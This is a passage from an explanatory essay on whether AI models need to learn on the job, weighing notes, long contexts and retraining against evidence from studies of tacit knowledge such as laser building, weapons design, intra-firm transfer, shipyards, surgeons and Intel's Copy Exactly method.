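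Sutskever's picture is similar, but it depends less on combining anything. In the same conversation with Patel in November 2025, he said that the term AGI sets the wrong target. He said humans are not AGIs by that standard, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagines releasing something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor, with a period of trial and error as part of the release.

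Patel then suggested that copies in different jobs would merge what they had learned and become functionally superintelligent. Sutskever replied that he thought very rapid economic growth was possible, since there would be strong pressure to use such efficient workers. He found the rate hard to predict because the world is large, different parts of it move at different speeds, and some countries would regulate more strictly than others.

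A model that learns quickly would be valuable even if no one found a way to merge copies. The payroll firm could let one copy learn its customers' habits for a few months and then duplicate that copy.

In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt tried to estimate the size of the effect. He put a brain's lifetime computing at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. He thinks vastly superhuman systems would follow almost immediately if a model learned as much from each example as a person does, with no more computing than a brain uses. The change would be slower if such learning needed far more computing.

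### Other grounds for the same conclusion

Karpathy also thinks that agents need to learn on the job, but he sees this as one of several things they lack. In October 2025 he told Patel that they also weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers well and couldn't handle enough kinds of input. He estimated that it would take about a decade before an agent could do the work of an employee or intern, based on intuition from about 15 years in the field.

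One of Karpathy's examples shows how general knowledge can get in the way of local knowledge. While building a small chatbot called nanochat, he wrote his own routine to synchronize eight processors during training. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard component instead, because most code on the internet uses it. Karpathy would like to remove much of what models have memorized and keep only a "cognitive core" that can solve problems and look things up.

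Karpathy also thinks language models are missing a learning stage that people go through in sleep. During the day a person builds up something like a context, and during sleep the brain transfers some of it into its connections. He suggests that a model might review its sessions, generate practice material from them and train on that, perhaps changing only a small set of weights for each user.

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains many other minds. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and it has to keep adjusting to the part it is in. On this view, no amount of training before release could replace learning afterwards. Sutton is happy with copying,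 and he expects people to copy robots that have already learned and let the copies keep learning from there.

But Javed disagrees with Patel about merging. He wants to teach his own version of a model something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. He and Sutton expect many minds that share a design but have different experience, because no one system could learn everything. If they are right, a model that learns every job at once will be much harder to build than Patel suggests. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that current models can't.

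Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, begin with how children and animals learn. A toddler with a new toy may try it out or watch another child, and switches between the two without help. AI systems depend on human experts to choose the data, decide which kind of training comes next and check the results, much of which the toddler does for herself. A larger training set won't remove this dependence, because real life always contains unfamiliar cases and keeps changing.

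Dupoux and colleagues propose a design with one system that learns from observation, another that learns from action, and a third that controls when each one runs. To find good starting settings for all three, developers would simulate millions of lifetimes in a process like evolution. Dupoux and colleagues present no experiments to support the design, and they admit that the simulations would be very demanding.

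These researchers also disagree about how long the problem will take to solve, although they don't all have the same achievement in mind.

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| A writer of *AI 2027*, replying to Patel | Flexible learning during use | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | Learning any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
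| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| Karpathy, speaking to Patel | Agents that can do an employee's work | About a decade from 2025 |
| Sutton and Javed, speaking to Sequoia Capital | Much better methods for continual learning | They hope within a couple of years |
| Dupoux and colleagues | Fully autonomous learning of broad scope | Probably decades |

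*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, differs from Patel's forecast by four years because it has AI systems first becoming superhuman programmers and speeding up AI research. An invention that seems due in 2032 would then arrive in 2028. In December 2025 Patel thought it very implausible that systems that learn so poorly could discover how to learn well, but in June 2026 he treated the question as open and left it for another essay.

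## The case that notes, long context and retraining will do

A model may not need to learn as people do to keep a job. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert replied to Patel that wanting to make language models more human is the mistake. He compares the AI industry to aircraft builders, who stopped copying birds, and thinks it is now turning the Wright brothers' machine into a Boeing 737. He argues that the systems built around language models will learn continually, even though the models themselves will never do so the way people do. He thinks Patel got poor results because human work takes an immense amount of context, which developers have only begun to supply.

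A reader of Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, objected that none of this updates the weights. Lambert answered that nobody has to update them, because models can learn from their context, and with more context, computing power and tools they will behave as if they had learned. He conceded that Patel's kind of AI would be better, but asked whether that matters if it is 20 years away. He also admitted that in the long run his approach goes somewhat against Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods of learning and search eventually beat systems built on researchers' own knowledge.

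In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers Patel's complaints one at a time. Patel's model wrote well after seeing four corrected paragraphs but then forgot his style, so Mowshowitz would start every session with a collection of such corrections. If Claude Code keeps undoing an improvement, the programmer can add a comment explaining why the code is there, as people do for colleagues, though Mowshowitz didn't know whether this worked yet. On Patel's saxophone example, he points out that the next student can have hundreds of thousands of words of notes, can build tools, and can start again from exactly the same state as often as the teacher likes. He is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. The model itself would still not have learned to play, but that may not matter to an employer who only wants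 the music.

Mowshowitz also thinks Patel compares a large investment in people with a small one in AI. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and years of residency before anyone profits from her work. Mowshowitz accepts Claude Opus's estimate that people spend one hour learning for every two hours they work. Hardly any company has put that much effort into one AI worker, and it makes sense to wait while new models keep arriving.

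### Three ways to carry experience forward

The view relies on three mechanisms, which differ in how far a lesson spreads.

| Mechanism | What it carries forward | Which copies benefit | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The full record of one copy's work | That copy only | At once, until someone clears the context |
| Shared notes and skill files | Whatever a copy or a person wrote down | Any copy that reads them | From the next session |
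| Periodic retraining | Patterns in the records that the developer trains on | Every copy of the later model | At the next release |

A skill file is a set of written instructions for one kind of task. A developer can write it once and give it to many copies of a model.

Some supporters call the combination prosaic continual learning, because every part of it already exists. When a copy finishes a task, it writes a few short notes that later copies will always have in their context, and longer documentation that they can search when they need it. At the payroll firm, a short note might explain what "stuck" means, and the documentation would describe which hospitals run their payroll on which day. Every few months, the developer trains a new model with better general skill in its weights. Local knowledge stays in files, and the new model inherits the old notes and tidies them up.

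People can hold only about ten things in mind at once, so anything they want to keep has to change their brains. A model can hold several novels in its context and read documentation about as fast as a person recalls a memory. Its successor also arrives within months. If these advantages are large enough, it may not matter much that models don't update their weights on the job.

The hard part is writing good notes. A copy has to work out which things a fresh copy wouldn't know, guess how it will react to reading them, and put them in as few words as possible. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory stored a lot of trivia, and the model Kimi K2.5 tended to bring up a stored note whether or not it was relevant. Developers could train models to do better. In one untested sketch, a copy writes notes after a task, and then a series of fresh copies use them on other tasks. The reward would be something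 like

R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n − λm,

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n copies, m is the length of the notes, and λ sets the penalty for length. About 89% of the later tasks would resemble the first one, 10% would be quite different, and 1% would be identical. The different tasks teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply.

Retraining could also become more frequent. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and whose scenario has a developer adding a round of fine-tuning every week, and later every day, with more and more data from real work. If the interval were short enough, this would be hard to distinguish from continual learning. But fine-tuning that often would need a solution to catastrophic forgetting, so existing methods would not be enough for this version of the proposal.

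### How much experience fits

A person reads or thinks the equivalent of perhaps 40,000 tokens a day, which comes to 1.2 million tokens in a month (40,000 × 30) and about 44 million in three years (40,000 × 365 × 3). Early in 2026, Transformer reported that several models had contexts of one to two million tokens. The larger of these contexts can already hold a month of a person's working experience, but three years would need a context 22 to 44 times as long as those models had.

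Using such a context is expensive. The Llama 3 model discussed in Patel's conversation with Karpathy keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token. A month of experience would take up 384 gigabytes and three years would take up 14 terabytes, about the entire memory of a GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Nvidia processors. With three years of experience, each copy of the model would need its own cabinet, plus memory for the model's weights. This cost may fall, because many newer models store less per token and hardware memory is growing fast.

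Computation grows as well. In a standard model, each token draws on all the tokens before it, so reading n tokens takes roughly n²/2 comparisons. A three-year record is 36.5 times as long as a one-month record and takes about 1,300 times as many comparisons to read. An operator can save the working data to avoid rereading the record, but each new token still has to draw on all of it. If a provider charges 10 cents per million tokens each time an agent reuses a saved context, and the agent takes 100 steps to resolve a support ticket, the context alone costs $12 per ticket with a month of experience and $440 with three years. That is too much for most questions about a payroll export.

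Relying on a long context also gives up the main advantage of copies, which is that they can combine what they learn. Two copies with three years of experience each would need an 88-million-token context to combine that experience, and a thousand copies would need 44 billion tokens.

Agents also get through text much faster than people. If one task takes 500,000 tokens and a copy does ten tasks a day, a day's work comes to five million tokens. That is too long for a million-token context, so the proposal needs notes. If the copy writes 1,000 tokens of notes per task, it adds 10,000 a day. With half the context reserved for the current task, the other half fills up in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens of notes a day, it would fill up in 500 days. Either way, years of notes will fit only if each model can compress the previous model's notes or move them into the documentation.

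The notes in this example keep 0.2% of what the copy read and wrote. That is plenty to record what "stuck" means, but it may not be enough to capture the engineer's sense that a log looks wrong. One of Lambert's readers at Interconnects compared a model with memory features to an amnesiac who relies on a very long diary, and argued that people retain a great deal that they never write down. Another pointed out that a biology student who becomes a researcher not only learns more facts but also improves her whole approach to problems. Lambert's answer, that models can learn in context, works better for the facts than for the approach.

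### What the laboratories have released

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company had some evidence that continual learning would be easier than it looks. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". Transformer quotes both remarks.

In 2026, Anthropic released a system of shared notes for AI agents. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes how agents save memories as ordinary files, in stores that several agents can use at once. A company might give all its agents a store that they can only read, and let each agent write to a separate store for the user it serves. A log records which agent and session produced each memory, so a developer can remove a bad one. The memory feature became available for public testing on April 23, according to the guide *Claude Managed Agents*.

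In May, Anthropic introduced a process called "dreaming" at its developer conference, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The process reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store without duplicates and outdated entries and leaves the old one intact, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) explains that this can reveal mistakes that several agents keep making but none could notice alone. Developers had to request access and could choose to approve changes before they took effect. The retailer Rakuten credits the memory feature with 97% fewer first-pass errors, though the figure is Rakuten's own and comes from a vendor's announcement.

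ChatGPT's memory has developed in the same direction, but for individual users. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, in 2024 the product mainly saved what users asked it to remember. From 2025 it also drew on past chats in the background, and the 2026 version revises memories as they go out of date. If a user plans a July trip to Singapore, it later changes the note to say that the trip is over. This addresses one of the worst problems of written notes, but it doesn't let a copy serving one user learn from a copy serving another.

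Neither company's announcement describes any change to the weights. Retraining on a customer's own work was on sale elsewhere by November 2026. Inc. Russia reported that Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, lets firms connect an openly available model to their software, collect feedback on its work and retrain it automatically. Its customers include Harvey, which uses it to teach models the details of contract analysis. Engram, another start-up, wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows the company the way an employee of several years does, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Models that rewrite their own weights were still at the research stage. They had made small gains on mathematics tests, and nobody had independently replicated the results, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

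Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as satisfying. Lambert could fairly point to these products as the kind of continual learning he expected. Patel meant a model that picks up a job as a person does, and in that sense the prediction had not come true by the end of November 2026. In February, Amodei had given an interviewer a reason for caution, saying that agents that learn on the job would bring new problems in keeping their behaviour aligned with what people want.

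### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks no amount of notes will turn a language model into a continual learner. His argument starts with imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce what someone else does. Language models acquire much of their ability this way, by predicting text that people wrote.

Imagine a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its weights over a million rounds until it plays well. A second system watches the whole process and learns to predict what the program will do next. Then the second system's weights are frozen, and it has to continue alone for another ten million moves. Byrnes doesn't think it would keep improving and find tactics it had never seen. The program improved through a very long series of weight changes, each building on the last, and the second system would have to reproduce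 their combined effect without changing its own weights.

His other example is a language model trained only on text from before the invention of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then given a linear algebra textbook in its context. The model passes the context through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model would have to build up all these ideas within one pass, then do it again for the next token. A student would need weeks or months, but by the end she would read the same page differently because her brain had changed. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at any hard problem the textbook didn't answer directly, though he acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment.

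Defenders of long contexts reply that a model can write as well as read. It can turn what it works out in its last layers into text and feed that text into its first layers on the next pass, so the number of layers doesn't limit the length of a chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own way of reading. Byrnes answers that such explanations only make the textbook longer, and that if the best textbook can't make eigenvectors clear in a single pass, adding the model's notes to it won't do so either. The defenders grant that current models are bad at explaining new concepts to themselves, but they see no proof that training couldn't fix this.

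Researchers have also trained models on records of other programs' learning, and some report that the models then learn new tasks from context alone. Byrnes finds these results unconvincing. Someone who watches a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game opponent may need only two, but this shows only that he learned how to beat that opponent, not that he learned how to learn. A convincing experiment would cut off the records before the original program had mastered its task, then check whether the model went on to surpass everything it had seen.

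Even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, his argument only partly weakens the case for notes in ordinary work. He thinks a model may need no real learning to do programming tasks that take a person eight hours, because it has read more code than anyone could read in a lifetime. The meaning of "stuck" at the payroll firm is a small addition to concepts that every copy already has. The firm's own software is a harder case if it has hundreds of unusual parts that make sense only in relation to one another. Byrnes expects models to do worst in such private systems, and a new engineer also needs months to understand them.

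### A million copies and their successor

Another reply to Byrnes is that human knowledge grew over thousands of years mainly because each generation taught the next. In an example from that debate, a million copies of a future model, Opus 9, each gather a week of experience, and a month later the developer trains Opus 10 on all of it, so no single copy would have to learn anything lasting. At 40,000 tokens a day per copy, the combined experience would be 280 billion tokens, or about a thousand times the 200 million words that Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood.

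Byrnes expects a model trained on its own work to get worse over time, because it would absorb its mistakes, become more confident in them and then make further mistakes on top. There is a mathematical reason to doubt that unfiltered output would help at all. If p is the model's own probability for each text x, and the developer trains a model q on texts sampled from p, the average error is

−Σ p(x) log q(x).

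This is smallest when q equals p, the model the developer started with. Given enough samples, training on everything the model wrote would therefore leave it unchanged. If the developer's sampling favours the most likely continuations, each round of training makes those continuations even more likely.

Anything new the model learns has to come from outside it or from selecting among its outputs. When a copy at the payroll firm recommends a restart and the hospital replies that the file is still waiting, that reply is information the model didn't have. Byrnes allows that training only on finished work, without the reasoning behind it, might help a little. His opponents would add human review and checks against experiments, much as a field turns laboratory notebooks into papers and then textbooks. Retraining should therefore teach the most in jobs where results are quick and clear, such as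 fixing software that has good tests. It would teach much less about decisions like hiring, where a firm may take years to learn whether it chose well.

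## The case that much organizational knowledge resists copying

Retraining can only use what somebody recorded, and copying a model duplicates only what is in its weights. Supporters of the fourth position think much of what an organization knows is in neither the records nor the weights. It lies in relations between people, in equipment that someone adjusted until it worked, and in practices the members share. A perfect copy of the payroll firm's best engineer would lack some of what makes her good at her job, such as her relationship with the colleague in the database team who answers when she calls.

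Most of the evidence for this view comes from sociologists and economists who studied attempts to transfer particular skills from one place to another.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Copying an AI model's weights would affect each kind differently.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort, according to Chicago Reference, a page about Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Some people don't describe it because they don't know how, and others because they don't want to, as the business blog Commoncog explains. The name of the engineer's helpful colleague is an example. Copying a model's weights would pass on even what a human expert would have kept quiet about, but the original model would first have to learn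 it by working in the organization or from records of people who work there.

Somatic tacit knowledge concerns what human bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle or hitting a tennis backhand. People can't describe these skills because of the way their bodies and brains work, but a machine whose skill is stored in a file can pass it on without describing it. A robot that had learned to balance could pass the ability to an identical robot, though one with longer legs or worn joints would have to relearn some of it. Language models mostly have no somatic knowledge, which matters little at a payroll help desk but would limit them in an operating theatre.

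Collective tacit knowledge poses the hardest problem for supporters of copying. Collins locates it in society rather than in any one person. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber's (2013) review of the book, explains that Collins compares the brains in a society to the connected neurons in a single brain, and regards individuals as parasites on what the whole society knows. Collins's example is cycling in traffic. Balancing is somatic knowledge, but a cyclist must also know when a driver is likely to give way, which depends on customs that vary between cities and change over time.

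Language models pose a problem for this part of the theory. Collins used algebra to show that no list of a practice's unspoken rules could ever be complete. A pupil has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, and on Tuesday as on Monday, but that it may stand for a different number in the next problem. Yet language models have learned to use *x* correctly from what people wrote, so a good deal of collective knowledge can evidently be stored in a model's weights. Copying would still transfer only the state of a practice at the time of training, and the practice goes on changing. If the payroll firm's staff start using "stuck" in March for a new kind of fault, every copy of a model trained in January will be wrong about the new meaning.

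### Who managed to build a laser

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied a case in which success was easy to recognize. A TEA laser produces a beam from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, which is difficult because electricity passing through gas at that pressure tends to form a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had one working in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The apparatus cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

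In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser. He interviewed their members in depth and later visited the North American laboratories that the technique had come from. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even though scientific journals had by then published a considerable amount about it. A member of Origin told him that an article contains enough to prove its authors have done the work, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

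Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser. Collins counted twelve important transfers of information between laboratories. In four, someone went to work at the source laboratory for a while, and the rest relied on visits and telephone calls. In two cases, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser himself, and both attempts failed. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful laser. It didn't work, they couldn't find out why, and they gave up.

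Secrecy explains some of this. Many of the university laboratories saw each other as competitors, and one scientist admitted that he always told visitors the truth but not the whole truth. But even generous hosts couldn't pass on everything, because they didn't know which features mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes one such feature, the lead between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode, which had to be short. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame like those they had seen, which held the capacitor close to the electrode. People who worked from a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, and this made the lead too long.

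Builders who did not know which details mattered could also make their work harder than necessary. One source gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

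These failures are much stronger evidence against relying on notes than against copying weights. A builder who doesn't know that the lead matters won't write it down, however good models become at taking notes. But if a model had learned to build the laser by practice and had always placed the capacitor high up, its copies would put it there too, even if none of them knew why. The copies might still fail in a laboratory with different components, where they would need to know which features of the original arrangement to preserve.

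Collins admits that he chose a favourable case. The field was new, so scientists had not picked up its unspoken skills as students, and the work was experimental, so the skills were visible. The lead problem was also relational. Once people understood it, anyone could explain it in a sentence. But some relational knowledge stays unsaid for a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a measurement of how little energy sapphire loses when it vibrates. Western laboratories first managed to repeat the measurement in the summer of 1999, 20 years after Russian scientists had made it. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

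### The judgment of weapons designers

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that written knowledge is not enough to design nuclear weapons, even though physicists have published the basic science and governments have spent enormous sums turning it into working designs. They conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would partly have to reinvent the weapons. In the longer account in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they suggest that a break of about two generations might be long enough for this to happen.

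The two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. The designers had some of the world's fastest computers and very detailed simulation programs, but said they also needed judgment about when to trust a program and when a small irregularity mattered. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook but gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

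This judgment belonged partly to the group. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues, and no design went into production without extensive review. Production staff also had their own knowledge, because documents were never exact enough for someone else to repeat the work and they had learned how to fill the gaps. A copy of the best designer would have had his feel for the programs, but not his reviewers' objections or the machinists' habits.

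The early history of the atomic bomb provides a second kind of evidence. The wartime American laboratory at Los Alamos was planned for a few dozen scientists but had a technical staff of about 3,000 within three years, because practical problems that had seemed minor turned out to be very demanding. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the American design from a spy and still needed four years to produce its own version, slightly longer than the original project took. Britain needed five years, even though it had over twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a manual from memory.

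These durations are poor measures of tacit knowledge. Both countries also had to build the industry that produced the materials, and Britain gave the project fewer resources and could not retrieve the numerical results it had left behind in America. The interviews have a weakness too, because designers who stressed their own judgment were in effect arguing against a ban on the tests that kept them employed. MacKenzie answers that the minority who favoured a ban also stressed judgment, as did the computer specialists, who had more reason to claim that programs were enough. That is a fair defence of the interviews. The historical comparison shows that having a description did not make the work easy, but not how much of the difficulty came from unwritten skill rather than ordinary engineering.

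### Moving a good practice inside one firm

*Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) reports that knowledge is often hard to transfer even within a single company. Unlike competing laser builders or governments guarding weapons work, a company's units have the same owner and no legal reason for secrecy. Comparable units of one firm still frequently differed in performance by a factor of two, and by a factor of ten in the most extreme cases, although the better method was already somewhere in the company.

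Szulanski studied 122 attempts to transfer 38 practices within eight companies, including AT&T Paradyne, British Petroleum and Rank Xerox. He asked the companies only for practices that needed the coordinated work of many people. For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit that wanted it, and a third party. He received 271 replies, a response rate of 61%.

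He then looked for the weighted sum of nine possible obstacles that best matched a weighted sum of five measures of difficulty. The two sums had a correlation of 0.87. The weights indicate how much each obstacle contributed:

| Possible obstacle | Weight |
|---|---|
| The receiving unit lacks the background to understand and apply the practice | 0.53 |
| Nobody knows exactly why the practice works | 0.34 |
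| The two units have a distant or difficult relationship | 0.33 |
| The receiving unit lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The wider organization gives little support | 0.10 |
| The practice has no proven record | 0.09 |
| The source unit does not seem reliable | 0.09 |
| The source unit lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The receiving unit is poor at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

Managers usually blame rivalry and lack of incentives when a good practice doesn't spread. In Szulanski's results, motivational obstacles have much smaller weights than the top three, which concern knowledge. He explains the negative weight by arguing that units good at keeping up new routines had also kept up their old ones, which they now had to unlearn.

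The evidence is correlational, so it cannot establish what caused the difficulties, and the sample included few failed transfers that a company had abandoned. Because many replies were incomplete, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 replies. A second analysis with 142 replies left the top three obstacles in the same order, but Szulanski warns that the sample may be too small to trust the other weights.

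If the top three weights are roughly right, copying a model would avoid much of the trouble. The receiving unit's lack of background would no longer matter, because the copy would have the same background as the original. A bad relationship between the units would also matter less, since nobody would have to teach anyone. Not knowing why a practice works would be harmless as long as the new site resembled the old one. If the sites differed, the copy would be like the laser builders who had new components and did not know which details to preserve. The practices in this study also needed many people, so copying a single model would transfer them only if that model had done everyone's part.

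### How fast organizations forget

Organizations may also lose knowledge that they aren't trying to transfer. In the usual learning curve, a factory benefits as much from a unit produced three years ago as from one produced last week. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, tested this assumption on the American shipyards that built Liberty ships in the Second World War. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of these standard cargo ships over four years, according to *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999). So many copies of one product offer an unusually good chance to observe learning.

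In place of total output, Argote and her colleagues used a stock of knowledge that could shrink:

Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁,

where Kₜ is the stock in month t, qₜ₋₁ is the previous month's output, and λ is the share of old knowledge that survives each month. With λ equal to 1, the formula gives the ordinary learning curve. They estimated a value of around 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have only about 3% (0.75¹²) of its knowledge left after a year. They also found that yards that opened later started out more productive, but that once a yard was running, it did not seem to learn from the others.

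The estimate of forgetting has not held up well. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the yards using original records from the National Archives, which let him account for changes in what each yard was building. A yard needs more hours to build an unfamiliar ship, and an analyst who treats all ships as alike will mistake the extra hours for forgetting. Thompson found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". The two analyses of the same industry therefore give estimates of the knowledge remaining after a year that range from 3% to all of it.

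Some of the learning is also doubtful. Thompson (1997), in an earlier draft of his paper on learning, showed that rising output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, coincided with more machinery per worker and lower quality. The later ships were more likely to develop serious fractures that endangered their crews. The shipyards are therefore weak evidence that human organizations forget quickly, and supporters of copying should not rely on the 3%.

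*The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) applied a similar method to 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania over a year and a half. The stores belonged to one chain, but ten franchisees owned them. The cost of making a pizza fell as a store gained experience, but about half of what the store had learned seemed to disappear within a month if the store didn't renew it. Because the method is similar, this estimate may have the same weakness as the one for ships.

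They also found that stores learned from other stores with the same owner, but not from stores with different owners. The chain gave all of them the same brand and standard procedures, so the difference probably came from managers who knew one another and talked. Even in fast food, which is about the easiest kind of work to put in a manual, some of the useful knowledge spread only through personal contact.

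### The same surgeon in two hospitals

When knowledge passes from one person to another, the second person may be less able than the first. Huckman and Pisano (2006) avoided this problem in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* by studying surgeons who operated at more than one hospital during the same period. Their data covered 38,577 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania. They measured quality by the share of patients who died, adjusted for how ill the patients had been.

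Huckman and Pisano found that a surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations he had recently done there, while operations he had done elsewhere made no significant difference. The surgeon was the same in both places, so the additional skill must have depended on something at the hospital. The researchers have some preliminary evidence that it was familiarity with the hospital's staff and equipment.

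A surgeon who operates at two hospitals is the closest human case to running the same model in two places, because he brings all his knowledge to each. The result suggests that a copy of an experienced AI worker would lose some of its value at a new site even if it had learned everything the original knew. But the surgeons brought years of training to the second hospital, and the study measured only what local practice added to that. Causation could also run partly in the other direction, if other doctors refer more patients to a surgeon at the hospital where he does well.

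### Copying a factory without understanding it

If success depends on details that nobody has identified, one solution is to copy all of them. The chip maker Intel has done this perhaps more thoroughly than any other organization. *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* (1998), by the Intel engineer Chris McDonald, describes how the company moves a manufacturing process from the factory that developed it to others. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps that affect one another in ways engineers don't fully understand. Intel used to let each new factory choose better equipment or adjust the process. Each change looked sensible on its own, but yields (the share of chips that work) fell and took a long time to recover.

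Under Copy Exactly!, engineers duplicate everything that might affect the process, unless it is physically impossible to do so or a change would bring an overwhelming advantage. This includes machines, suppliers, settings and even plumbing. They then check that the two factories match at four levels:

- what goes into each machine, such as gases and temperatures;
- what each machine does, such as how fast it deposits material;
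- measurements taken on the silicon during production;
- the electrical behaviour and yield of the finished chips.

If results differ at a later level, the engineers look for a difference at an earlier one. According to McDonald, factories that followed the method soon had yields comparable to the original's. This is the company's own account, but the reasoning fits what Collins saw among the laser builders. The British group with the failed replica had also tried to make an exact copy, but they could not check each part against the original.

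The method shows that an organization can reproduce a practice it does not fully understand, much as an operator does when copying a model's weights. It is also very expensive. The new factory's staff still need training, and the original has to keep running for comparison. No site can adopt an improvement until all the others do, so the company gives up some local learning to keep the factories alike. A ministry or a hospital could hardly do the same, because it can't duplicate its citizens or patients.

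### The weakness of the competition

Supporters of the fourth position cite these cases because they all show that useful knowledge is hard to move. But nearly all the failures happened to people and human organizations, so the difficulty hurts the institutions that AI systems would compete with at least as much as it hurts AI systems. A new branch of a company starts without much of what the old branch knows, and so does a new employee. To have an advantage, an AI system needs only to pick up more of this knowledge than they do, or pick it up sooner.

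A small improvement could be worth a lot. Suppose a company has ten branches that do the same work. The best one handles 100 cases a day and the other nine handle 50 each, a gap of the size that Szulanski found fairly often. The ten branches together handle 550. A method that closed only half the gap would raise the nine to 75 each and the total to 775, an increase of 41%. The company would then be far ahead of its rivals, even if the other half of the best branch's advantage were impossible to copy.

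How much of an organization's knowledge resists copying also depends on how much of the organization consists of people. In a firm like Patel's, the weapons designer's reviewers would be software too, and an operator could copy them along with the designer. Equipment, customers and the law would still differ between sites. Copying would therefore transfer a larger share of the knowledge in a firm staffed by software than in a hospital.

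The first copy of an AI model would still have to learn the practice somehow. The designer who could not write his textbook would probably have had as much trouble writing instructions for an AI agent, and the laser builders who concealed details from visitors would have concealed them from a competitor's model.

### A model that spread the habits of the best workers

The strongest evidence that a model can learn a practice from records of people's work comes from a customer-support department. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions by text chat for a company that sells business software to small American firms. The company gave about 1,600 of them an AI assistant, some earlier than others. The assistant's developer had combined an OpenAI GPT model with training on past chats, labeled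 by whether they had gone well and whether they came from a top performer. The assistant read each conversation as it happened and suggested replies, which the worker could use, change or ignore.

With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled workers solved about 30% more, and the quality of their work improved too. The most experienced and skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it.

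This pattern fits the idea that the assistant was passing on what the best workers did. A tool that only sped up typing should have helped everyone. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also compared the text of conversations and found that weaker workers began to write more like strong ones. No top performer had to explain anything to a novice, and the two might never have met. The main obstacles Szulanski identified, the newcomer's lack of background and a distant relationship with the source, did not prevent the transfer.

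When the software broke down, novices still worked faster than they had before they first received the assistant. The gain was larger after longer use and among those who had followed the assistant's suggestions more closely. So novices had learned some of the practice that the model had picked up from the records, rather than only pasting in answers.

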